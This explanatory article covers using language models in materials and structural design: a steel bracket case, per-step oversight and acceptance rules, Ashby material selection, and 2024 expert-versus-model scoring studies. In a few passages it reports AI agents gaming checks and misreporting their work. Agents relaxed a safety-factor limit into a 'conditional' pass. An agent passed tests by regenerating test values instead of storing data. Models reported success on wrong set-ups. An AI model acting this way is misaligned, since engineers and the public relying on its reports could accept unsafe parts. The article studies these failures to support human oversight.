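# Using language models for materials design decisions: reliability, checks and human oversight

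## How a model's answer becomes a materials decision

Language models are AI systems trained to continue text. They can answer questions, write code and operate other software. Engineers and materials scientists use them to choose a material for a part, find its properties or judge whether a design will hold. The model may return a material's name, a number, a program or a verdict such as "pass". Each of these is a recommendation, which becomes a decision when somebody orders the material, releases the drawing or puts the part into service because of it.

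The conditions a language model's output must meet before anyone may act on it depend on how close the part works to the limit of what its material can bear. They can be fairly relaxed if the part has strength to spare. Near the limit, a 10% error in a strength or a load can make the difference between a sound design and one that fails, and a wrong figure from a language model reads as smoothly as a right one.

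### One bracket, from requirements to approval

In mechanical design, engineers usually write down the requirements, screen out materials that cannot meet them, rank the rest, collect property data for the leading candidates, calculate the stresses, test, and approve, often returning to earlier steps. In *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, Wilke (2026) used nine agents to take a steel L-bracket through most of that sequence. The agents were language models set up to take several steps by themselves with software tools, and all ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The only input was a photograph of the bracket against a wall, and the run took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar.

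Requirements state the loads, the available space and the service conditions. A shelf-bracket brief in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) has the usual level of detail. It specifies aluminium 6061, a depth and height of 150 mm, two screws, a 600 N downward load on the top face and a minimum thickness of 3 mm. That is enough to optimise a shape, but a decision about strength would also need the required factor of safety, the number of load cycles and the temperature. Wilke's agents had no brief. The part looked like a domestic shelf bracket, so they assumed a load of 200 N, the weight of about 20 kg, from common shelving practice, and every later stress scales with that guess.

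*Introduction to Engineering Materials* (2025) counts more than 500,000 commercial materials. Screening first removes those that fail hard limits on temperature, corrosion or density, and the rest are then ranked by a measure that fits the part. For example, to carry a pull F, a rod of strength σ needs a cross-section of F/σ. Its mass is its length times its density times F/σ, so the material with the highest ratio of strength to density gives the lightest rod. A language model can supply candidate names and write the code that sorts them. Wilke's bracket already existed, so the agents had to identify its material instead of choosing one. From the zinc plating and the type of product, they named a cold-rolled mild steel, AISI 1008.

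Stress is force divided by the area that carries it, and one megapascal (MPa) equals one newton per square millimetre. Yield strength is the stress at which a material begins to deform permanently. The agents then entered a yield strength of 200 MPa for the steel as a conservative value, with no certificate or test to support it. For critical parts, engineers instead use design allowables, which are strength values set low enough, based on statistical analysis of test data, that nearly all of the material exceeds them.

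A 200 N load spread evenly over a 125 mm arm has the same bending effect at the corner as a single 200 N load at the arm's midpoint, so the bending moment there is 200 × 62.5 = 12,500 N·mm. A flat bar 25 mm wide and 2.5 mm thick has a section modulus (its geometric resistance to bending) of 25 × 2.5² / 6 = 26 mm³. Dividing the moment by the section modulus gives a stress of 480 MPa. The factor of safety is the part's strength divided by its expected stress, here 200 MPa / 480 MPa = 0.42. The agents required a factor of 1.5, which allows a stress of only 133 MPa, so the bracket failed the requirement.

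The agents also ran seven analyses of the original bracket, writing the input files for a finite element program, which divides a part into small elements and computes the stress and deformation in each. They then doubled the thickness to 5 mm, which lowered the stress at the bend to 157 MPa and raised the safety factor to 1.28. The agents recorded a "conditional" pass, although the factor was still below the required 1.5. The redesign fails under an acceptance rule that sets the stress limit at 133 MPa beforehand. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) found that a model can calculate correctly and still reach the wrong verdict.

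Wilke later measured the real bracket. Its arm was 150 mm long and its steel 3.0 mm thick, whereas the agents had estimated 125 mm and 2.5 mm. In the same formula, the measured values give a stress of 400 MPa and a factor of 0.5. The verdict doesn't change, partly because the two errors happened to have opposite effects on the calculated stress. If the agents had overestimated the thickness by 17% instead of underestimating it, they would have understated the stress by more than a quarter. Wilke measured only the dimensions and mass, so the steel grade, yield strength and load remained assumptions.

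Tests and approval come last. Under the US rotorcraft rules in eCFR's *Title 14*, the online text of the federal aviation regulations, a structure must carry the largest load expected in service without permanent deformation, and normally 1.5 times that load without failure. Applicants may rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable; otherwise they must run load tests. A language model can draft the test plan and the report, but the results must come from measurements on the part. According to Wilke, a registered engineer then gives approval, personally certifying the assessment and carrying the legal liability.

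### Where an answer comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt x and everything written so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer y₁, y₂, … is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model generates a yield strength the same way it generates any other text. Unless it has access to an outside source, it does not look the value up or compare it with a measurement.

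Repeated runs can differ because the software usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. If one figure has a probability of 70% and another 30%, about three runs in ten will give the second. Agreement between runs is weak evidence that a figure is correct, since a wrong figure with a probability near 100% will appear almost every time. Providers also change the models they offer. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026), a test of 25 models on four materials tasks, includes an 18-month study of GPT models in which performance varied by 9 to 43%. The tasks concerned electronic properties, crystal classes and links in a database of facts, so the range does not apply to yield strengths. But the variation is reason enough to record the model version and date with any answer someone may use later.

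When a model answers from memory, it relies on information stored in its parameters during training. Retrieval adds text from a document or database to the prompt for the model to use. *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization* (2025) used both methods with GPT-4o, an older model. From memory, the model proposed titanium alloys for a part that had to be strong and light. It then took compositions and properties from a titanium handbook and selected one alloy, Ti-185, as the starting point. The alloy's estimated density was 4.70 g/cm³, above the limit of 4.36 g/cm³, so it needed further refinement.

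In a tool call, the model writes a command, separate software runs it, and the result returns to the model as text. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (Chandrasekhar, Barkley and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 33 engineering routines that divides the work this way. The model chooses a method and chains the steps, while ordinary programs compute every number that matters and return it with a check, such as a hand calculation beside a finite element result. If the check fails or cannot run, the result is still returned but marked as unverified. The library is meant to prevent arithmetic slips, wrong units, formulas applied outside their range and confident answers with no evidence. Chandrasekhar and colleagues leave a controlled comparison to later work, so whether agents make fewer of these errors with the library remains an open question.

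A solver does the arithmetic reliably but does not correct wrong inputs. In *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026), the request for a simulation of a steel L-bracket already contains the yield strength, 250 MPa. In Wilke's run, the model inferred the 200 MPa from a photograph. Either figure becomes a line in an input file, and the resulting stress plot looks equally authoritative. A reviewer would need provenance, the record of where a number came from, to know which value was given and which was inferred.

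Unlike language models, specialised property predictors learn from materials data rather than general text, and they typically take a composition or an arrangement of atoms as input. *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (Van, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes several. GNoME combined neural networks with quantum-mechanical calculations to identify over 2.2 million new stable materials, and MatterSim learned from 17 million calculated structures to simulate how atoms interact across a wide range of temperatures and pressures. Neither is a source for the yield strength of a steel bracket, which depends on how the mill rolled and heat-treated the steel. The survey also lists fracture and large-scale failure among the subjects that such models have hardly touched. An agent can call a predictor as a tool, in which case the predictor's errors enter the agent's answer.

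### Present use

Much of the current work is at the prototype stage. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) covers 88 projects from a materials and chemistry hackathon in September 2025. More than 40 used agents, and over a third used retrieval. One project, SCARA, predicts corrosion risk in steel and recommends alternative alloys. Research on generated parts has moved from judging whether a shape looks right to testing whether the part would work. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) pairs 50 design briefs with explicit requirements and uses finite element analysis to check the results. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) targets a factor of safety between 2.0 and 5.0 with the smallest possible volume.

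In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. The model could adjust about 1,650 values of the stent's geometry and run 15 simulations of roughly two hours each. It lowered the chosen measure of strain in the stent's bends by 32%. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, lowered it by about a tenth from the same starting design and with the same number of simulations. An earlier design from the model, 25% better than the original on the same measure, also went through an independent, more detailed simulation of the full deployment, where it was 14% less strained than the original. Both figures come from simulation. A person still wrote the simulation set-up because, according to Starostina and colleagues, weaker models accept wrong set-ups and report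 success.

### What makes an application high-stress

An application is high-stress when small errors can cause failure because the working stress is close to the material's limit, or because the part carries repeated loads or operates at high temperature. Yield strength does not measure a material's resistance to repeated loads, heat or cracks, so each requires a separate property.

Fatigue is failure under repeated load, at stresses that would do no visible harm if applied once. A shaft turning at 3,000 revolutions a minute goes through a million load cycles in under six hours. Creep is slow stretching under steady load at high temperature. A 100 mm turbine blade that creeps by 1% ends up 1 mm longer, even if the stress never reached yield. Fracture toughness is resistance to crack growth. In a wide plate with a central crack of length 2a under stress σ, the crack spreads when σ√(πa) reaches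 the toughness. At a stress of 300 MPa, a material with a toughness of 50 MPa√m tolerates a crack about 18 mm long. Halving the toughness shrinks the tolerable crack to a quarter of the length, about 4.4 mm.

NASA's (2021) standard for 3D-printed spaceflight parts gives limits for all of these. A metal part counts as having low structural demand only if it meets every limit that applies to it; otherwise, it counts as having high structural demand.

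| Check | Limit for low structural demand |
|---|---|
| Loads | Well defined or bounded |
| Damage from the environment | Only from temperature |
| Margin on ultimate (breaking) strength | At least 0.3 |
| Margin on yield strength | At least 0.2 |
| Local permanent strain | Below 0.005 |
| Fatigue, many small cycles | Stress range at most 80% of the fatigue limit; 60% on surfaces left as printed |
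| Fatigue, few large cycles | No predicted permanent strain in each cycle |
| Crack growth | 20 times the required life |
| Creep | None predicted |

Margin here means the allowable strength divided by the product of the working stress and the required factor of safety, minus one. With a required factor of 1.5, a yield margin of 0.2 therefore requires a strength 1.8 times the working stress. NASA wrote these figures for printed metal in spacecraft, and other industries would choose other numbers, but the list can still be used to test whether a part is high-stress. Wilke's bracket is, with a yield margin of −0.72, or −0.15 in the thicker version, so even a household fitting can be a high-stress application. NASA grades the harm a failure would do separately, from Class A for catastrophic or mission-ending failures to Class C for negligible ones.

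The margin also measures how much error in a model's answer a design can tolerate. If everything else is correct, a yield margin of 0.2 allows the strength figure to be up to 20% too high before the part loses its required factor of safety, while a margin of zero allows no overstatement.

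## Deciding which design steps a model may take part in

A language model is well suited to writing a program that draws a part, because the task takes a person hours and software can measure the result in seconds. It is much less suited to choosing the load, which takes judgement and which no program can confirm. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, therefore decides for each step whether to use AI, and never for a design as a whole.

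The engineer first divides the work into units, each uniform enough for one arrangement to cover it. A stress report, for example, splits into two units because a program can compare its numbers with the solver's output, but an engineer has to judge whether it is clear and complete. For each unit, the engineer writes down what the output must achieve, how a model takes part, the acceptance rule (the condition an output must meet before anyone uses it) and the fallback (what happens if the output fails).

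### Six arrangements

Tan distinguishes six ways of running a unit.

| Arrangement | The model produces | What releases the result | What the release establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | The result | A program tests it against a written rule, with the same answer every time | This result meets the rule, if the program is sound |
| Statistically calibrated admission | The result | A score passes a threshold set on a sample of outputs with known errors | The error rate among accepted results is below a stated level, with stated confidence |
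| Human adjudication of AI output | A draft | An authorised person accepts it, perhaps after revision | Somebody with authority accepted it |
| Human judgement with AI advice | Labelled advice | An authorised person writes the result | Somebody with authority decided |
| Retained conventional tool | Nothing | An established tool runs within its valid range | No AI output replaced the tool's |
| No AI | Nothing | People do the work | No AI output contributed |

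A fixed series of questions determines a model's role in each design step. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing of value, the tool stays in use. If AI cannot usefully contribute or is not permitted to, people do the work. If a model may contribute but its output may not become the result, that output serves only as advice. In the remaining steps, the model may produce the result, which is checked by a program or a calibrated threshold if either exists. Otherwise, a person accepts or rejects each draft.

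A checker counts only if it has already been written. Tan applied this test to the record of an earlier analysis from April 2026 and found 22 items to classify. People had judged AI output in 14 of them and used AI advice in six, and conventional tools had done the other two. The record described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence showed only unrecorded human judgement. None of the 22 items had all the evidence required before a model may take part, such as proof of who had authority to accept a draft.

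The arrangements establish different things, so they can't be ranked from weak to strong. A program might confirm that a bracket is 5.0 mm thick, while an engineer judges that it suits a kitchen wall. The program's answer is more certain but covers much less. Only a program and a statistical threshold that apply the same rule can be compared fairly. In that case, a sound program accepts nothing that breaks the rule, whereas the threshold may let a small share through. However, the program might also reject most of the good outputs. A threshold also needs a stream of similar cases, so it is no use for a one-off bracket. Supporting an error rate below 1% takes about 300 accepted cases without an error. A signature records who accepted a draft, but the draft may still be wrong.

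### A sound check of an incomplete rule

The requirement for a shelf bracket is roughly that it holds the shelf safely for years. No program can test that sentence. Somebody has to turn it into a rule, such as "the stress under 200 N is at most 133 MPa", and then write a program that applies the rule. The program may misapply it, for instance by mixing units. The rule may also leave out part of the requirement, and this one ignores rust, a person leaning on the shelf and screws pulling out of the wall. If E means that the check accepts an output, S that the output meets the rule and R that it meets the requirement, a sound check guarantees

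E ⇒ S

for every valid input. It does not guarantee E ⇒ R. Tests, and sometimes a proof, can deal with faults in the program. But when the requirement is in ordinary language, nobody can generally prove that the rule captures it. An engineer approves the rule on evidence such as a clause-by-clause comparison, and the approval can be mistaken. When a model drafts the rule, the draft is a unit of its own that a person must accept.

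Whether the thicker, 5 mm version of Wilke's bracket passes depends on how the rule is worded. The simple bending formula gives a stress of 12,500 / (25 × 5² / 6) = 120 MPa, which is under the limit, but Wilke's finite element analysis gives 157 MPa, which is over it. A rule that specifies only "stress" lets the engineer pick the calculation that passes. With the arm length that Wilke later measured, the formula gives 144 MPa, and the bracket fails by that method too.

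*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, because it regenerated the test's predictable values instead of saving them. Nobody had specified that the store must keep the data it receives. A design agent seeking the lightest bracket under a fixed stress rule could likewise remove material that the rule does not require. Krentsel and colleagues argue that a rule can match the requirement exactly only for narrow properties, such as the sum that an 8-bit adder must output. The same adder's timing and heat tolerance would need further rules.

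A rule that checks more requirements can catch hundreds more faulty parts. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) had eight models write 2,400 computer-aided design (CAD) programs, each meant to draw one part. Of these, 1,030 ran and produced a valid solid, but only 432 also met the stated requirements on dimensions, features and ease of manufacture. A rule that required only a valid solid would have accepted the other 598. Strength needed a separate check. Of 1,809 attempts to simulate generated parts, 554 ran to completion but showed that the part violated an engineering limit or differed too much from a reference part in stress or deformation. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest. Newer ones may fail less often, but a rule that required only a valid solid would still accept parts like those 598 from any model.

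### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the procedure on a segment of wing spar, the beam that runs along a wing and carries its bending load. The segment was 2.4 m long, made of the aluminium alloy 7075-T651, clamped at one end and loaded at the other. The analysis was divided into 17 units. Conventional tools handled six, including meshing, solving and the comparison with the criteria. A person adjudicated AI drafts in four and made the decisions with AI advice in another six. The remaining unit, the CAD program, went through a deterministic check. Tan fixed the criteria, tools and acceptance rules before the run.

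Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the CAD program in 40 seconds, without access to the checker or to the reference program that an engineer had adopted. The checker ran the program, opened the resulting file in a fresh process and made 23 checks on the geometry, with positions and radii accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre. Tan had previously tested the checker on 15 deliberately damaged versions of the reference, and it rejected them all, including one with a hole 1 mm out of place and another that printed the correct overall dimensions even though a hole had moved.

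After a rejection, the model would get two more attempts, using only the original instructions and the list of failed checks. If both failed, an engineer's own program would have to pass the same checks, and if that failed too, the work would stop.

The model's program passed all 23 checks at the first attempt, so the fallback went unused. One success is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 CAD tasks. The best combination, which also used Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 61% of full marks, with partial credit. In the wing-spar run, the checker protected against a bad drawing. Tan answered in person the separate question of whether the geometry suited the analysis.

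The stress criteria had two conditions. The stress had to stay below the design allowable for yield, and it had to settle as the mesh became finer, changing by no more than 5% between the medium and fine meshes. These are the results at the highest load:

| Quantity | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change | Permitted change | Strength criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flange stress | 182.6 MPa | 246.5 MPa | 25.9% | 5% | At most 469 MPa |
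| Stiffener stress | 98.4 MPa | 117.8 MPa | 16.4% | 5% | At most 462 MPa |
| Web stress | 177.5 MPa | 183.9 MPa | 3.5% | 5% | At most 462 MPa |
| Buckling factor | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | 1% | At least 1.5 |

The flange stress was only 53% of the allowable value, but neither it nor the stiffener stress had settled. All four stress criteria therefore went to engineering judgement instead of passing. Buckling passed because it met both conditions.

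The run also revealed a gap in the approved rule. Tan had expected an unreliable local peak at the clamped end and had excluded the 0.20 m of flange next to it. The highest remaining stress then appeared at the opposite end, where the load enters, which the rule did not cover. Between the two ends, the flange stress changed only from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa. Excluding the loaded end as well would have let Tan declare the flange sound, but Tan calculated that figure only after recording the verdicts and left them unchanged. Any new exclusion should go into a new version of the rule, fixed before another run.

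This may seem too strict, since the flange stress would have to rise by another 90% to reach the allowable, and an engineer might reasonably conclude that the spar is strong enough. But that conclusion depends on a guess about how much further a stress value that has not settled can rise, and the procedure attaches a person's name to that guess.

Tan ran the analysis once, approved the criteria, reviewed the checker's code and made all the engineering judgements. The criteria came from the project, not from an aviation authority. Tan does not claim structural safety or certification. Tan also does not claim that the procedure saved time, because there was no manual run to compare it with. The case shows that an engineer can follow the procedure, but whether it makes designs safer is still unknown.

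### The bracket, unit by unit

Wilke's bracket divides into nine units. Another engineer could draw the lines elsewhere, and the arrangements might change with them.

| Unit | Model's role | Acceptance rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load and required factor of safety | Advice: lists loads that the brief leaves out | An engineer fixes both in writing before any calculation | No calculation until the load is settled |
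| Length, width and thickness | None | Two caliper readings agree | Measure again |
| Steel grade and yield strength | Advice: suggests likely grades | The value traces to a certificate for this steel or a test on it | Test a sample |
| CAD program | Writes it | A program measures the solid and finds every dimension within tolerance | Two more attempts, then an engineer's version through the same check |
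| Simulation input file | Drafts it | A program matches loads, supports, units and material to the approved values; an engineer accepts the simplifications | An engineer writes the file |
| Stress calculation | None | The solver finishes and the stress at the bend settles | Refine the mesh; if the stress still moves, an engineer decides |
| Comparison with the limit | None | The settled stress is at most the yield strength divided by 1.5 | Redesign |
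| Redesign | Proposes a thickness | The new version passes the checks again | An engineer chooses the thickness |
| Release | None | An engineer signs | The bracket stays out of use |

In Wilke's run, agents estimated the dimensions, assumed the strength and gave the verdict. In the procedure described here, agents do none of these steps. Measuring thickness with calipers is more accurate than estimating it from a photograph, and the verdict only requires comparing two numbers, which can be done without a language model.

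The third column does not include the model's opinion of its own work. *TO-Agents* (2026) gives one reason. Its agents adjusted the settings of topology optimisation, a method for deciding where to put material in a part. In some runs, an AI judge approved a structure that failed the human criteria, which concerned appearance. The agents also did not reliably follow explicit constraints. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) treats a model's statement that it has finished as another proposal for fixed rules to accept or reject, and limits the number of steps to prevent endless rejections. For CAD, *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) recommends that software reject such a statement until the agent has seen measurements of its final geometry. The paper warns that a part that passes every check can still be unfit for its function.

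A fallback should also distinguish a bad design from a check that did not finish. *WingBench* (2026) reran 1,913 wing shapes that had failed at the meshing stage. With the default settings, the software rejected 408, accepted one and stopped without a clear result on the other 1,504. With a different mesh setting, it accepted 605. An accepted mesh does not mean the wing is good, but a shape discarded at this stage never gets the analysis needed to judge it.

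The list of units can be incomplete. If an engineer reviews only the units that the automatic checks don't cover, nobody looks at anything missing from the list. The bracket table, for example, has no row for the screws and the wall, so a bracket could pass every row and the shelf could still fall.

### Reviewing everything by hand

An engineer could skip all this and personally check whatever the model produces. This has advantages for a single bracket. One person is responsible for the whole design, nobody spends a day writing a checker for a part with only a few dimensions, and an experienced reviewer may notice a problem that no rule covers, such as crumbling plaster.

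Tan objects that blanket review does not by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which specification. The number of checks is also a problem. The wing-spar analysis had 21 solver input files, and a program made 33 to 35 checks on each, about 700 in all. A person making that many checks would tire. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, is a separate risk.

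Checking only part of a model's work is a poor compromise. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers, not people, on drafts of company financial figures. The reviewers caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup in the source documents, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to cover every line. The paper assumed that each lookup takes 3 minutes and each missed error loses 10 hours. Nine lookups therefore take 27 minutes, and checking every line saves time overall if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts are faulty. A structural failure does far more damage than the loss of 10 hours. If the damage is equivalent to 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to 0.045%, so complete checking of a high-stress part is worthwhile almost regardless of how good the model is.

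Complete checking still needs something correct to check against. Extra reviewers who work from the same documents can all miss the same omission, as Krentsel and colleagues point out. Tan works out what this means for a comparison between a checked model and the existing process. The result applies to work that recurs, with a sound checker and a fallback that does as well as the existing process on the rejected cases:

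gain = P × (q − g)

Here P is the share of outputs that the checker accepts, q is how often people get those same cases wrong under the existing process, and g is how often an accepted output obeys the rule but misses the requirement. If P is 80% and q is 3%, the share of sound results rises by 1.6 percentage points when g is 1%. It falls by 1.6 points when g is 5%, so leaving the work to people would be safer.

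Reviewing every row by hand is sensible for a single bracket whose bending calculation an engineer can redo in minutes. The reviewer still needs a limit that nobody can relax afterwards, the way Wilke's agents relaxed theirs.

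## Asking a model for candidate materials

Wilke's bracket already had a material, but an engineer who has only a set of requirements for a part must choose one. A language model will name several candidates in seconds. To judge them, the engineer needs an independent way to tell which materials meet the requirements and which of those is best. Michael Ashby, a materials engineer at Cambridge, developed a widely taught method for doing this.

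### Ashby's method

The method starts from four statements. The function is what the part does, such as carrying a bending load. The constraints are conditions it must meet, such as a length, a load or a service temperature. The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise, often mass or cost. The free variable is a dimension the engineer may still change. Materials are screened against the constraints and ranked by the objective.

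Consider a solid square beam, 500 mm long and fixed at one end, that carries 2,000 N at its free end. It should be as light as possible, and the side b of the square is free. The largest bending moment M is 2,000 × 500 = 1,000,000 N·mm. A square has a section modulus of b³/6, so the stress is 6M/b³. That stress may not exceed the strength σ divided by the required factor of safety n. The smallest side that satisfies this is

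b = (6nM/σ)^(1/3)

and a beam of length L and density ρ then has the mass

m = ρLb² = L(6nM)^(2/3) × ρ/σ^(2/3)

The requirements fix L, n and M, so the lightest beam comes from the material with the highest σ^(2/3)/ρ, the index for a light, strong beam.

The table compares three alloys with a factor of safety of 1.5. The aluminium values come from ASM's *Aluminum 7075* (2024), a data sheet for the T6 heat treatment. The titanium alloy and steel values are round figures for illustration, and the strength of 4340 steel depends heavily on its heat treatment.

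| Material | Yield strength | Density | Index | Side of the beam | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7075-T6 aluminium | 503 MPa | 2.81 g/cm³ | 22.5 | 26.2 mm | 0.96 kg |
| Ti-6Al-4V titanium | 880 MPa | 4.43 g/cm³ | 20.7 | 21.7 mm | 1.04 kg |
| 4340 steel | 1,100 MPa | 7.85 g/cm³ | 13.6 | 20.2 mm | 1.59 kg |

The steel is more than twice as strong as the aluminium, yet its beam is 66% heavier. Engineers often make this comparison on an Ashby diagram, which plots strength against density on logarithmic scales. Materials with the same beam index lie on a line of slope 3/2, and materials above it make lighter beams.

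The best material can change with the dimension that is free to vary. Suppose the available space fixes the beam's height h and only its width can vary. The required width is then 6nM/(σh²), and the index becomes σ/ρ, the same as for a rod in tension. Titanium now comes first with 199, ahead of aluminium with 179 and steel with 140. If the width is fixed and the thickness can vary, as in Wilke's redesign, the index is σ^(1/2)/ρ and aluminium leads by more than it did for the original square beam. The choice also depends on whether the aim is to minimise weight or cost. For the original square beam, steel is the cheapest of the three materials to buy if its price per kilogram is less than 60% of the aluminium's and less than 65% of the titanium's. A request for "a light, strong material for a beam" doesn't specify which dimension can vary or whether cost matters, so any answer that names a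 single material involves a guess.

Aluminium's lead over titanium is also small enough to depend on the data sheet. It disappears if the aluminium's yield strength is below about 445 MPa. MakeItFrom's *7075 T6 Aluminum* lists 480 MPa, and Smiths Advanced's *7075 aluminium sheet* gives a minimum of 470 MPa for sheet 1.5 to 3 mm thick, so aluminium stays ahead with either value. But Aerospace Metals' *Aluminum 7075 T73 7075 T735x* (2023) lists 435 MPa for the same alloy after a different heat treatment, which lowers the index to 20.4 and puts titanium first. An answer of "7075" is therefore incomplete without the heat treatment.

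Most of these strengths are typical values. United Aluminum's *Aluminum Alloy 7075 Data Sheet* warns that such values are for comparing alloys, not for design. They are good enough to rank candidates, but the final calculation needs design allowables. Any figure a model supplies also needs a separate check.

### The same beam at 200 °C

Now suppose the beam has to work at 200 °C. MakeItFrom's *7075 T651 Aluminum* lists 200 °C as the alloy's maximum temperature for mechanical use, and the site's page for the T6 version lists the same limit. An engineer who requires any temperature margin therefore screens out 7075, however high its index, which leaves titanium first and steel second.

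The index can also show how much strength the aluminium would have to keep at 200 °C to hold its rank. The 503 MPa applies at room temperature, and alloys can lose further strength the longer they stay hot. If titanium lost no strength at 200 °C, aluminium would need at least 445 MPa to remain first. If titanium lost 20%, aluminium would need 356 MPa. Below about 235 MPa, aluminium would fall behind steel too, assuming the steel lost no strength. The order of titanium and steel is much less sensitive to strength loss, since titanium would have to lose 47%, with no loss in the steel, before steel overtook it.

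The best material for the cold beam is unsuitable for the hot one, so a useful model has to change its recommendation when the conditions change. In early tests, language models' scores for some materials hardly changed with the conditions.

### Experts and models in 2024

Grandi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Material Selection*, asked 136 people with experience of choosing materials to score nine material families from 0 to 10 across 16 scenarios. The families were steel, aluminium, titanium, glass, wood, thermoplastic, elastomer (rubber-like plastic), thermoset (plastic that sets permanently) and composite. The scenarios combined four products (a kitchen utensil grip, a sports helmet, a spacecraft component and an underwater component) with four criteria (light weight, high strength, heat resistance and corrosion resistance). The survey produced 10,544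 scores.

Three models then answered the same questions: OpenAI's GPT-4, the open model Mixtral, and MechGPT, a smaller model with extra training on the mechanics of materials. All three are now old, so their results are not a guide to current performance. Each model answered in four ways: scoring one material per prompt, doing the same after seeing two examples, scoring all nine materials in one prompt, and describing how a material would perform before scoring it (chain-of-thought prompting).

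For each model score ŷ, Grandi and colleagues averaged its distance from the scores y₁ to yₙ that individual experts gave the same material in the same scenario:

mean absolute error = (|y₁ − ŷ| + … + |yₙ − ŷ|) / n

They also calculated a z-score, the number of standard deviations the model's score lies above or below the experts' average. The table gives the mean absolute error, with the mean z-score in brackets.

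| Prompt | GPT-4 | Mixtral | MechGPT | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One material at a time | 2.95 (+0.45) | 3.24 (+0.72) | 3.02 (+0.18) | 3.07 (+0.45) |
| With two examples | 3.12 (+0.49) | 3.23 (+0.50) | 3.27 (+0.57) | 3.21 (+0.52) |
| All nine together | 2.91 (+0.38) | 2.86 (+0.27) | 3.37 (−0.31) | 3.05 (+0.11) |
| Chain-of-thought | 3.48 (+0.82) | 3.31 (+0.79) | 3.33 (+0.08) | 3.37 (+0.56) |

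A mean absolute error near 3 doesn't show whether the models scored materials higher or lower than the experts did, although the paper at one point describes it as scoring them 3 points higher. If half the experts give a material 2 and the other half give it 8, every score from 2 to 8 has a mean absolute error of exactly 3, including the experts' average of 5. Even an expert would do badly on this measure. If expert scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, two experts picked at random would differ by 3.4 points on average, and a score equal to the experts' average would have a mean absolute error of 2.4.

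By z-score, the models rated materials higher than the experts did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When the models rated one material at a time, their ratings averaged 0.45 standard deviations higher, or about 1.4 points if the standard deviation is 3. The models tend to overrate materials, but by less than half as much as the misreading suggests.

Some scores barely changed between scenarios. Mixtral gave titanium a 9 almost regardless of the product or criterion, with a standard deviation of 0.25 over the 16 scenarios, which is what fifteen 9s and one 8 would produce. MechGPT usually gave titanium an 8, and GPT-4 usually gave thermosets a 7. The experts' standard deviations for single materials ranged from 2.85 to 3.23. These aren't directly comparable with the models' figures, because part of the experts' spread is disagreement between people, which a single model answering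 once per scenario cannot show. But a score that stays at 9 for both a kitchen grip and a spacecraft part reflects titanium's general reputation and carries almost no information about the design.

Chain-of-thought prompting made GPT-4 and Mixtral worse on both measures and increased GPT-4's running time from 3 to 57 minutes. Describing one material without comparing it to alternatives may emphasize its merits and raise its score, but nobody has tested this explanation. The effect was not universal, since MechGPT had its best z-score with this prompt. The result is also weak evidence about the many current models that reason by default before answering.

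Scoring all nine materials together gave the lowest average error, but it was only 0.02 points lower than scoring them one at a time. Mixtral improved clearly and GPT-4 slightly, but MechGPT got worse because it gave many materials a zero. The stronger reasons to use this prompt are that it cut GPT-4's run to 35 seconds and lets the model compare the candidates, which choosing a material requires.

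The experts' scores are opinions, and GPT-4's scores may sometimes have been better. The largest gap was for elastomer in a lightweight kitchen utensil grip, which GPT-4 scored 6.2 points above the experts. Since the scale stops at 10, the experts' average can't have been higher than 3.8, yet soft rubbery grips are common on kitchen tools. GPT-4 also scored wood 5.5 points above the experts for a lightweight underwater component, but there the experts' lower score is easier to understand.

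### The MSEval dataset

*MSEval* (Jain, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) makes the survey answers public so that others can test their own models. The dataset has 138 rows, one per respondent. A full row contains 144 scores, plus the person's years of experience and familiarity with choosing materials. Only 67 people answered every question.

The release acknowledges that its nine material families hide differences between alloys, which limits its use for high-stress parts. The mild steel in Wilke's bracket, with a yield strength of 200 MPa, has a beam index of 4.4, less than a third of the 13.6 for 4340 steel. The survey groups both as "steel", so one score cannot be right for both. The scenarios also leave out cost, regulations and other project constraints. Each has only one criterion, whereas real parts have several that conflict.

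In a companion study with GPT-4, *Material Selection Using Large Language Models* (Jain, Grandi and colleagues, 2024), the model's average score fell within one standard deviation of the experts' average for eight of the nine families, all except titanium. This test is lenient, although the study presents the result as encouraging. With a standard deviation near 3, scores can fall anywhere in a band about 6 points wide on a 10-point scale. The averages also combine all 16 scenarios, so a model that gave each family the same score in every scenario could pass.

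### Repetitions with newer models

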